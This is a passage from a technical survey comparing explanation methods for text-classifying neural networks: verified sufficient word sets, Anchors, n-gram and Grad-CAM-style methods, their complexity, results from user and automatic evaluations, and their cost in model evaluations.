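The team trained fully connected and convolutional networks to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Twitter messages, and IMDB film reviews. They explained 40 texts from each dataset, half of them positive. The SST and Twitter texts had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB texts had 25 to 100, although full IMDB reviews can run to 2,315 words.

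The networks were small, with three to six layers and 1,300 to 18,000 parameters. Kim's filters alone have 360,000 weights. Each word had a vector of only five numbers, because larger vectors make verification harder. Accuracy was 82 to 89 per cent on SST, 77 to 81 on Twitter, and 69 to 81 on IMDB. The explanations of 100-word texts are for fully connected networks, while the published examples for convolutional networks use 25-word texts.

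The paper gives running times for ε-balls, without separating the two kinds of network:

| Radius ε | Words in the explanation | Seconds, maximum universal subsets | Seconds, hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 | 64 ± 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 | 340 ± 335 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 | 3,563 ± 3,536 |

The ± figures seem to be half the range. If so, the first algorithm took between 0.6 seconds and 85 minutes at the largest radius, and the second between 28 seconds and almost two hours, the time limit. The size of the text alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long an explanation will take.

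The plain hitting-set algorithm ran out of time on three of five examples chosen to show the benefit of the extra counterexamples. With the extra counterexamples, it solved those three in 79 to 1,521 seconds. The other algorithm solved two of the three in under a second but took 931 seconds on the third, which the improved hitting-set algorithm solved in 159. Someone with two processors could run both and stop when either finishes. The team used nearest-neighbour boxes for most of their results, partly because they made verification faster.

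The explanations exposed some faults in the models. One fully connected network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the explanation showed that it relied on "not" without recognising the double negation. The team also tested whether a decision depended on a name by searching for a sufficient set without it. For "Derrida" in one SST sentence, no such set existed, so changes to the name's vector could change the prediction. This test needs only one verifier call, on the set of all words except the name, because if that set is not sufficient, no smaller one is.

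The paper also compares explanations of the same text for a fully connected and a convolutional network and marks the words they share. Differences between the two explanations are hard to interpret because a text can have several smallest sufficient sets. Even two identical copies of the toy classifier could receive different explanations, "great" for one and "excellent" for the other. A proper comparison of models requires all the smallest sets. The method can find them by testing every other set of the same size, but this takes many more verifier calls.

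### Anchors: a probability instead of a proof

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, replaces the guarantee with a probability. An anchor is a set of words from the text, and its precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when those words remain and the others vary at random:

precision(A) = P(f(x) = f(ξ) | x contains all words of A),

where ξ is the original text. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of the idea, looks for the shortest anchor whose precision reaches a chosen threshold. Since the exact precision is out of reach, the method estimates it from samples and guarantees only that the chosen anchor has high precision with high probability.

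Suppose the sampler deletes each word outside the anchor with probability one half. In the five-word example, {excellent} and {great} each have precision 1, while {plot} and the empty anchor each have precision 0.75. With a threshold of 0.95, Anchors finds the same two answers as the exact method. Estimating one candidate's precision to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes at most about 740 model evaluations, by Hoeffding's inequality. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, and Anchors works for any classifier.

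Users also see an anchor's coverage, the share of samples that contain all its words. *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows an example in which a four-word anchor for a positive prediction has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that, because of how Anchors samples, maximising coverage amounts to choosing the shortest anchor.

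Anchors can leave out an important word when it is repeated, because it treats each occurrence separately, whereas LIME removes them all together. Suppose a classifier labels a text positive only if it contains "excellent", and a review uses the word five times. Independent deletions remove all five copies in only one sample in 32, so the empty anchor has precision 0.97 and passes the threshold. *A Sea of Words* proves that Anchors can omit words in this way when the classifier is a simple if-then rule.

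La Malfa and colleagues checked how many anchors are also sufficient sets in their sense, using boxes around the 15 nearest words for fully connected networks and the 25 nearest for convolutional ones:

| Network and dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Share provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
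| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

So a precision of 0.995 is not evidence of a guarantee. But the table doesn't show that anchors fail when someone replaces words with real alternatives, because a counterexample in the box may be a vector that belongs to no word. Testing the neighbouring words themselves would show whether real replacements also change the prediction. The team also points out that Anchors was never designed to give such guarantees. Their method can repair an anchor by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make the set sufficient.

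### N-gram sets from the pooling layer

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, look for sufficient sets among the n-grams that a text CNN keeps after max-pooling. An n-gram's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the filters for which it produced the maximum value. With a softmax output, they subtract the n-gram's average relevance for the other categories and call it positive if the result is above zero.

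They compute the relevances with a modified relevance propagation, which divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions instead of the plain sum. In their example, four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. Dividing by −1 turns −3 into 3, the largest positive share, while dividing by 7 keeps the signs correct. But the modified relevances no longer add up to the output. Starting from the score before softmax, as Arras and colleagues do, also keeps the signs correct, because the share of 3 is then multiplied by the score of −1 and becomes −3 again.

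To test a set, the method inhibits n-grams by setting the pooled values of their filters to zero. A set of positive n-grams is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the method inhibits all other positive n-grams. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze keep the n-grams that count against the category, because without them a few positive words would easily suffice. An n-gram is necessary if inhibiting it alone changes the prediction.

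The algorithm removes the weakest positive n-grams first and stops when the prediction changes. This takes one full pass and then repeated runs of the layers after pooling, which receive 120 values in the largest networks they tested. In a network of Kim's design with two categories, the difference between the category scores is a sum of one contribution per winning n-gram plus a constant. Removing the smallest contributions first then gives a smallest set, without any search through subsets. (The published pseudo-code for necessary n-grams has a loop that never starts, so anyone who uses it should work from the definition.)

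The networks had filters one to three words wide and accuracies between 74.8 and 88.9 per cent on sentiment and question classification. For "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", the n-grams "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient for predicting the numeric-answer category. A sentiment classifier, trained on only 2,250 sentences, classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" as a necessary feature. When the researchers removed "not", the prediction became positive. They judged the results from examples like these and compared the relevances with LIME's on two sentences, so the evidence for the method is thin.

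These sets also lack the guarantee of La Malfa and colleagues' sets. In the five-word example, the filter's only winning n-gram is "excellent". Inhibiting it sets the output to 0, so the method classifies "excellent" as both sufficient and necessary and leaves out "great". But deleting "excellent" from the text itself leaves the prediction positive. The method correctly identifies the pooled values that the last layer needs, but not necessarily the words that the text must contain to get the same prediction.

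### How hard the questions are for one text

Could a better algorithm avoid these long running times? Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for classifiers with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They compared free binary decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees), perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and multilayer perceptrons with ReLU units. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added global versions of the explanation questions, which require the answer to hold for every possible input.

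In each cell of the table, the first entry is for one input and the second is for all inputs. P means that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. In NP, a program can quickly check a "yes" answer given a certificate, such as a set of features. In coNP, it can do the same for a "no" answer, given a certificate such as a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ is like NP, except that the program may also call a solver for NP problems, counting each call as one step. Π₂ᵖ is the same as Σ₂ᵖ but for "no" answers. #P is for counting problems and includes the hard cases of Shapley values. Every entry except P is complete for its class, meaning the problem is among the hardest in that class.

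| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP | coNP / coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP / P | P / coNP | Σ₂ᵖ / coNP |
| Is this feature redundant (in no minimal sufficient set)? | coNP / P | coNP / coNP | Π₂ᵖ / coNP |
| Is this feature necessary (in every sufficient set)? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP |
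| What share of the possible completions keeps the prediction? | P / P | #P / #P | #P / #P |

A perceptron's prediction for one input is easy to explain because each feature makes a fixed contribution. One can sort the features by contribution and check whether the k largest are enough to guarantee the prediction. A ReLU network has exponentially many candidate sets, and checking even one is coNP-complete. La Malfa and colleagues use the verifier for this check.

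The easy entry for necessary features corresponds to leave-one-out deletion. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, so one extra model evaluation is enough to check it. No word is necessary in the five-word example.

Barceló and colleagues also studied the smallest number of inputs one must change to flip the prediction. The problem is in P for decision diagrams and perceptrons but NP-complete for ReLU networks, even those with only a few layers, so they needed a finer classification of hard problems to separate shallow networks from deep ones. Under a standard assumption, and with limits on the size of the weights, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This supports the intuition that shallow networks are easier to explain, but both depths are far greater than that of a text CNN of Kim's design.

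### When the global question is easier

For perceptrons, finding a smallest sufficient set is harder globally than for one input, but for decision diagrams and ReLU networks it is easier. Bassan and colleagues trace this difference to the number of minimal sets. A single input can have exponentially many. For example, if a 20-word text stays positive as long as at least ten of its words remain, any ten words form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets. But a model has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient set, which contains every feature that can change the prediction for at least one input.

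In the five-word example, where each feature is the presence of a word, this global set is {great, excellent}. Classifying every shortened version of the text requires knowing whether each of these two words is present, although either word is enough for the original. Because the set is unique, a program can find it by trying to remove each feature once, in any order. For a ReLU network, the number of verifier calls this takes grows linearly with the number of features, while finding a smallest local set takes an exponential number.

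For a text CNN, a global sufficient set is easier to find but less useful. The network's inputs are word positions, and max-pooling lets a decisive word appear in any of them, so every position can matter for some text and the set will normally contain them all. Using the vocabulary instead of positions gives a long list of every word that ever changes a prediction. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) mentions no earlier work on whether sufficient explainers exist for structured data such as strings, where an explanation is a part of the structure.

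A rule such as "every text that contains 'excellent' is positive" would tell a reader more. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines global sufficient reasons as conditions that guarantee a category for every input that meets them. It establishes the complexity of global necessary reasons, which are conditions that every input in the category must meet, and leaves sufficient reasons to future work.

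Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the global guarantee to an average probability. For one input, fixing an additional feature can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same, because the feature may count against the category. Removing features one at a time can therefore stop before reaching a minimal set. Averaged over all inputs, fixing more features never lowers the probability, so the same procedure does reach a minimal set. If a fixed dataset replaces the set of all inputs, the procedure runs in polynomial time for any model that computes its predictions in polynomial time. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a local explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size.

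The guarantee is weaker for text because the probability for a review depends on the other reviews in the dataset that agree with it on the chosen words. A few dozen words may be enough to make most reviews unique. Each unique review agrees only with itself, so its probability is 1 whatever the classifier does.

### Worst cases and small networks

The hardness results for ReLU networks don't automatically apply to text CNNs, which are a special case, but checking whether a set of words is sufficient under deletion is coNP-complete even for text CNNs with filters of width one. The hardness follows by reduction from the set-cover problem, which asks whether k of the given sets together contain all elements. Each word stands for a set. One group of filters has a filter for each element, which responds to every word whose set contains that element and counts against the category. Another group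 has one filter for each word and counts in favour. With suitable output weights and bias, some shortened text changes the prediction exactly when k sets are enough.

This rules out an algorithm that is fast for every text CNN and every text, unless P = NP. It concerns how running time grows as texts and networks become larger, so it can't be used to predict how long the check takes for a particular trained network. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. A polynomial bound is also a poor guide to actual running time. If the number of filters is fixed at 300, the width-one problem becomes polynomial because only the winning words matter, but checking all possible winners can take on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps.

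For short texts, it is practical to test every subset of the words. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets. With the stored products described for LIME, running Kim's network on all of them takes about as much arithmetic as 3,500 normal passes, fewer than the 5,000 LIME uses by default. A program can then go through the subsets from largest to smallest, marking one as sufficient if the text reduced to those words keeps its category and every subset with one more word is also sufficient. This finds all minimal sufficient sets under deletion, with certainty and without a verifier. A 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to test.

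Enumeration also can't cover the continuous regions that La Malfa and colleagues use, so their guarantee still requires a verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For networks that sum separate functions of single features, its method reduces the number of verifier calls from exponential, or linear for easier versions of the task, to logarithmic. A text CNN's score is also a sum, but each term is a filter's maximum over the whole text and so depends on every word, which means the method doesn't apply.

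## Do costlier explanations explain better? Tests with people and with measurements

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods they compare. Two broader studies include text CNNs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed 488 people explanations from nine methods and scored how well they could use the explanations. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used automatic measurements and compared CNNs with recurrent networks and transformers. The methods that need the most computation scored best on some of these tests, but methods that need a single backward pass scored higher on others.

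### Explanations from the pooling layer

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network has a hidden layer of 150 units between max-pooling and the output. The filter thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues work only with a single output layer, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed two new methods for networks with more layers.

Grad-CAM-Text first measures how much each pooled value supports category k:

E_kj = max(∂s_k/∂p_j, 0) · p_j,

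where s_k is the category's score before softmax and p_j is the pooled value of filter j. A word's score is the sum of E over all the winning n-grams that contain it. The method then adds up the word scores within each winning n-gram and shows the n-grams with the highest totals, skipping any that overlap. For evidence against the category, it keeps the negative derivatives instead of the positive ones.

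Each filter gives the same credit to every word in its winning n-gram, so "the" in "the excellent" gets as much credit as "excellent". This does little harm here because readers see whole n-grams. The backward pass stops at the pooling layer and takes about 23,000 multiplications, a quarter of the number the filters use for a single word position.

Grad-CAM-Text is based on Grad-CAM, a class activation mapping method for images. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the first class activation maps were for networks that average each filter's scores over all positions instead of keeping the maximum. When a single output layer follows the averaging, each position has an exact share of the category score. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks. It weights each filter by its average gradient over all positions and adds up the weighted filter scores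 at each position.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM-Text disagree in the five-word example. The gradient is 1 at "excellent" and 0 at the other four positions, so the filter's weight in Grad-CAM is 1/5. Multiplying the filter scores (2, 0, 0, 3, 0) by 1/5 gives "great" 0.4 and "excellent" 0.6. These would be the exact shares of the output if the classifier averaged its scores. With max-pooling they aren't, but they show that the filter also responds to "great". Grad-CAM-Text gives "excellent" 3 and "great" 0, like relevance propagation. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each position's score by the gradient at that position, gives the same result. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM as a correction, because Grad-CAM's averaging can produce maps that misrepresent the model's prediction.

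The other new method trains one decision tree per category to imitate the layers after pooling. Each tree takes the pooled values and predicts whether the CNN will choose its category. To explain how a text was classified, the method follows the text's path through the tree for the predicted category and collects the n-grams whose pooled values pass the thresholds along the way. An n-gram counts as evidence if its filter correlates more strongly with the predicted category than with any other in the training data, and as counter-evidence otherwise.

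Preparing the trees requires running the CNN once on every training text, but each explanation then needs only one model evaluation. The trees also provide a global explanation of the layers they imitate, but they are too large to be readable. For product reviews, each of the two trees had more than 5,500 nodes, and they matched the CNN's predictions with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85. For abstracts of scientific papers, the trees had 325 to 565 nodes and an F1 score of 0.89.

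### Three tasks for people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained one CNN to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative (F1 0.90) and another to sort abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics (F1 0.94). For the reviews, 367 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered questions, with three workers per question. For the abstracts, 121 graduates and postgraduate students in technical subjects did so, with one person per question.

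The participants had three tasks:

- **Choosing the better model.** They saw a text with the evidence for two CNNs' predictions highlighted and decided which CNN was more reasonable. The worse CNNs had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.85. The one for reviews had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and the one for abstracts had seen only one subtopic of each subject.
- **Guessing the prediction.** They saw only the evidence and guessed which category the CNN had chosen. All these predictions had a probability above 0.9.
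- **Judging an uncertain prediction.** They saw the predicted category, the probabilities, and the evidence for and against, and guessed the true category. All these predictions had a probability below 0.7.

Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. A right answer earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. Every method showed at most three pieces of evidence, either single words or n-grams of two to four words. DeepLIFT, one of the methods tested, is similar to LRP but distributes the difference between the text's output and the output for an all-zero input.

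| Method | Better model: reviews / abstracts | Guess prediction: reviews / abstracts | Uncertain case: reviews / abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
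| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, n-grams | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees, n-grams | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

LIME best helped people guess the model's prediction, even though it showed only three single words, while the n-gram methods showed up to twelve. This put LIME at a disadvantage, since random n-grams did much better than random words on the abstracts. On the reviews, however, LIME's lead over Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees was not statistically significant, and those two methods need only one model evaluation per text, compared with the 5,000 LIME used.

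LRP did poorly on this task, especially for wrong predictions. One possible reason is that it explains the score before softmax, whereas LIME explains the probability. A word that adds 5 to both the positive and the negative score gets a relevance of 5 from LRP, although it doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting the relevances for the other category would fix this but would require one more backward pass, and the study didn't test it. The use of pre-softmax scores can't be the whole reason, because Grad-CAM-Text also starts from them.

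No method reliably helped people choose the better model. For reviews, even the highest score, 0.07, was not significantly different from the score for random words, and participants agreed with each other barely more than chance. For abstracts that both CNNs classified correctly, the n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT reached 0.24 and 0.22. Participants tended to prefer the model with more text highlighted. This put the decision trees at a disadvantage because they usually show fewer n-grams for the better model.

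In the uncertain cases, people mostly followed the CNN. Even when the explanations were random words, they averaged a score of 0.53 on reviews that the CNN had classified correctly and −0.43 on those it had misclassified. Because half of the texts were misclassified, someone who always accepted the CNN's answer with full confidence would score 0, and most methods did no better. LRP with n-grams reached 0.17 on the abstracts, partly because its evidence could look wrong for the class the CNN had chosen. For one computer science abstract that the CNN assigned to physics, the evidence included "derive policy gradients", and the participant confidently chose computer science.

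The tasks also differ in how much they depend on faithfulness. A program that listed the words people associate with the predicted category, without using the CNN's weights, would help participants guess the prediction very well. In the task with two models, it would highlight the same words for both, so participants would have no basis for a choice. LIME's success is therefore mainly evidence that its explanations are plausible. In one review that the CNN narrowly classified as positive, LIME's evidence included "comfortably", from a complaint that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand", while LRP listed "are", "not" and "6". LIME's choice looks more sensible, but this doesn't show that it describes the CNN better.

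### Measurements on three kinds of network

Atanasova and colleagues criticise studies with people for measuring what appeals to the participants instead of the properties of the method. They trained five copies each of a CNN similar to Kim's, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT on three datasets. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews (835 tokens on average) and tweets (21 tokens). In all three datasets, people had marked the words that justify the correct answer.

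The study covers LIME, leave-one-out deletion, Shapley values estimated by sampling, and three gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU. The team combined the numbers for each word's vector into one score by either averaging them or taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

They measured five properties:

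- **Human agreement** is how highly a method ranks the words that people marked.
- **Faithfulness** is the area under the performance curve as the highest-ranked words are masked in steps of 10 per cent. A lower value is better.
- **Confidence indication** is the average error when a logistic regression predicts the network's confidence from the word scores.
- **Consistency across models** is the rank correlation between how differently two copies of a network process a text and how different their explanations are. Some of the copies were untrained.
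- **Consistency across texts** is the same correlation for pairs of texts in a single network.

The table gives the best result for each property on the tweets:

| Property | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement (higher is better) | 0.82, gradient | 0.71, gradient | 0.77, gradient times input |
| Faithfulness (lower is better) | 35.6, guided backpropagation | 36.8, gradient times input | 37.0, gradient times input |
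| Confidence error (lower is better) | 0.090, gradient times input | 0.087, Shapley sampling | 0.073, Shapley sampling |
| Consistency across models (higher is better) | 0.73, LIME | 0.67, gradient | 0.29, gradient |
| Consistency across texts (higher is better) | 0.04, leave-one-out | 0.24, leave-one-out | 0.41, LIME |

The team also rescaled the five measures to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. For the CNN, the best gradient method scored 0.88 on the sentence pairs, against 0.57 for LIME and 0.46 for Shapley sampling. On film reviews, the figures were 0.80, 0.57 and 0.65. On tweets, LIME beat the best gradient method by 0.68 to 0.64. The averages were higher for the CNN than for the other networks on the sentence pairs and film reviews, and the team suggests that explanation methods work better on small, simple networks.

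Some of the measures are hard to compare between networks. On film reviews, every method got its best faithfulness value on the LSTM, but the LSTM's F1 score was only 0.57, against 0.77 for the CNN, so its curve started lower. The correlations are also hard to interpret without a baseline. For the CNN on film reviews, random word scores had a consistency across models of 0.43, not far below the best method's 0.59.

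### Two deletion tests with opposite results

The faithfulness values for the CNN contradict the newsgroup experiments of Arras and colleagues:

| Word scores for the CNN | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| Gradient times input, vector length | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 |
| Gradient times input, average | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
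| LIME | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Shapley sampling | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The length of the gradient ranks words in the same order as the squared gradients of sensitivity analysis. The average of gradient times input ranks them in almost the same order as LRP, since this average is the word's contribution divided by the number of vector entries. LRP clearly beat sensitivity analysis in the newsgroup study, but here the order is reversed. Dividing every word's contribution by the same number can't change the ranking, although Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many values smooths out the differences between words.

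Leave-one-out deletion ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most, yet masking words in this order hurt the CNN less than masking random words on both film reviews and tweets. This comparison is approximate because the paper gives one set of random values for all three networks. Competition between n-grams could weaken the ranking after the first few deletions. The word scores and the masking test may also have used different replacements for a missing word. The paper marks the values that are worse than random but doesn't explain them. LIME and Shapley estimates did well in the deletion test of *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, also on a text CNN, so this table is not strong evidence that methods that run the model many times are unfaithful.

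The confidence results are easier to understand. For the CNN, averaged gradient times input had the smallest error on film reviews and tweets, and came second to Shapley sampling on the sentence pairs. With this method, the difference between a word's scores for two categories is its contribution to the gap between the CNN's outputs for those categories. Apart from biases, these differences add up to the gap. Because the gap determines the probability, a method with this property should do well whether or not it divides the credit sensibly among the words. Using the vector's length instead of averaging removes the property, and the error on tweets rose from 0.090 to 0.114.

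The methods also ranked differently on human agreement and faithfulness. For the CNN on film reviews, LIME agreed best with the words people had marked, but its faithfulness value was about ten points worse than the plain gradient's. On tweets, Shapley sampling agreed with people more (0.79) than LIME or leave-one-out deletion did, but its faithfulness value was worse than random. Even if the masking test has flaws, these results show that one measure can't replace the other.

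The study also reports how many floating-point operations each method uses, but the counts can't be complete. It gives about 4,160 operations for a gradient explanation of the CNN on tweets, although the CNN's filters need 180,000 multiplications at every word position. It reports more operations than that for producing random scores. Taken only as ratios, the CNN's film-review figures show leave-one-out deletion using about 80 times as many operations as a gradient, Shapley sampling 2,900 times as many and LIME 12,600 times as many. On the sentence pairs, LIME's reported count is only 1.7 times that of a gradient, which is implausible for a method that runs the model repeatedly.

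### Fidelity and user ratings

Cesarini and colleagues tested explanations of a linear support vector classifier trained on 40,000 film reviews. The classifier counts words and ignores their order, so the results may not apply to text CNNs, but the researchers included both local and global explanations and asked users about them.

A global surrogate's fidelity is the share of texts on which it agrees with the classifier. Fidelity was at least 0.99 for logistic regression, 0.86 to 0.90 for naive Bayes and 0.76 to 0.88 for a decision tree. The high figure for logistic regression is unsurprising because it is also a linear model. Fidelity would probably be lower for a text CNN, where a word affects a filter's maximum only if no other words score higher.

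To test local explanations, the team changed several words and measured the correlation between the sum of their scores and the change in the output. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, LIME reached a correlation of 0.91 and took 1.1 seconds per explanation. SHAP, a package for estimating Shapley values, reached 0.78 in 40 seconds. QII, another method based on Shapley values, reached 0.95 in 3.3 seconds. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available and QII was too slow, while LIME still took 1.1 seconds.

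The team then showed 42 people four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Scope | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights from logistic regression | Global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision-tree rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Subgroup of texts | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | One text | 2.55 | 2 |

People preferred the global explanations, apparently because the words in them were more obviously about films. Those who chose the decision tree mentioned words "really related to the movie". These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, and the participants had no way to check the explanations against the classifier.

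When the same people classified reviews themselves, Anchors shortened their response times the most, so the team calls it the most useful method. But response time is a limited measure of usefulness, because someone who trusts a misleading hint can also answer quickly.

### Cost in model evaluations

The table compares the local methods on a common scale, for a 20-word sentence and for a 326-word review like those used to test L-Shapley. It lists backward passes separately because they aren't model evaluations.

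| Method | Evaluations, 20 words | Evaluations, 326 words | One-off work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 1, plus 1 backward pass | none |
| DeepLIFT | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 1, plus 1 backward pass | none if the reference output is stored with the text's length |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 1, plus a partial backward pass | 1, plus a partial backward pass | none |
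| Decision trees on pooled values | 1 | 1 | one run per training text, then fitting |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | none |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 21 | 327 | none |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | about 80 | about 1,300 | none |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 477 | 8,127 | none |
| Anchors | up to about 740 per candidate | up to about 740 per candidate | none |
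| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| KernelSHAP | chosen by the user | chosen by the user | none |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1 million | about 10⁹⁸ | none |
| Table of single-word scores | 0 | 0 | one run per vocabulary word |

Sarpong and Commey likewise count one backward pass for gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, and say the computation for exact Shapley values grows with 2^d for d features. They describe the whole range as seven orders of magnitude, but exact Shapley values exceed that once a text has about 24 words. The table omits minimal sufficient sets because the computation they need depends on the verifier, and a single verifier call can take longer than thousands of model evaluations.

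Methods that ran the model more times did not consistently score better. LIME, with 5,000 runs, gave the best evidence for guessing a prediction, but Grad-CAM-Text came close on product reviews with a single run. LRP with n-grams did better than LIME on abstracts the classifier was uncertain about. In the automatic tests, gradients had the higher average for the CNN on two of three datasets. SHAP predicted changes in the linear classifier's output less well than LIME and took almost 40 times as long.

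More computation does help within a single sampling method. For example, it made KernelSHAP's rankings more stable. But extra samples only bring an estimate closer to the quantity the method defines. If the reader wants to know something else, a more precise estimate is no more useful.

Some disagreement between methods would remain even with unlimited computation. In the five-word example, leave-one-out deletion, LRP and the Shapley value assign "excellent" scores of 1, 3 and 2, respectively, although all three are computed exactly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that disagreement between methods reveals something about the model only if the methods make the same choices, such as what replaces a missing feature.

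### The same counts on a transformer

The number of evaluations matters more when each one takes a lot of computation. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network to predict the word scores that LIME or SHAP would give for a transformer's decision. The transformer produces a vector for each word and another for the whole text. The small network transforms both vectors, and the similarity between the results is the word's score. Each new explanation therefore needs one run of the transformer and very little further computation.

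For long sentences and the largest of the four transformers, which has 355 million parameters, PLEX took 11.21 billion operations. LIME or SHAP with 4,096 altered texts took 40.8 trillion, about 3,600 times as many. That is about 10 billion per altered text, so nearly all of the saving comes from avoiding repeated runs. Running Kim's CNN 4,096 times on a 20-word sentence takes about 25 billion multiplications, roughly as much arithmetic as two to five runs of this transformer, and storing the products reduces this further. LIME may therefore be practical for a text CNN even where it takes too much computation for a transformer.

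Rahulamathavan and colleagues tested their own method, PLEX, and much of their evidence is its agreement with the methods it learned to imitate. In the emotion-detection task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word for nearly 80 per cent of the sentences, but their top three words overlapped by only about half. The paper's claim of more than 92 per cent agreement is closer to its finding that 91 to 98 per cent of words with non-negligible scores had the same sign under PLEX and SHAP. Removing the top one to four words chosen by PLEX lowered accuracy about as much as removing those chosen by LIME or SHAP, which is better evidence because it involves the classifier itself. Even so, a network trained on LIME's scores will tend to learn LIME's errors too.

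PLEX also has to be set up once for each classifier. Computing LIME scores for the training sentences took about an hour, and training the small network took about six. PLEX then explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 altered texts. At these speeds, PLEX saves time only after about 4,900 explanations, though it would be fewer for longer sentences or more altered texts.

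## From single texts to a ranking: Shapley values for filters at a bank

Banks use text classifiers to sort complaints, emails and other customer messages, and they must be able to explain these models to regulators. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, developed at the American bank Wells Fargo, that explains single texts and then combines the explanations into a ranking for the whole model. The method computes Shapley values for the outputs of the filters instead of for the words.

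They tested it on Amazon reviews of electronics, using 50,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The classifier has 150 filters, 50 each of widths one, two and three. A linear layer and a sigmoid function turn the 150 pooled values into the probability that the review is positive. Each word vector has 100 entries and stays fixed during training, and every review is padded to 1,000 words.

### From filters to phrases

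Explaining one review takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier and store the 150 pooled values with their winning n-grams.
2. Apply KernelSHAP, the regression that estimates Shapley values, to the output layer alone, with the pooled values as the players.
3. Give each filter's Shapley value to its winning n-gram.
4. Where several filters selected the same n-gram, keep one copy and add up the values.
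5. Merge overlapping n-grams into longer phrases and add up their values too.

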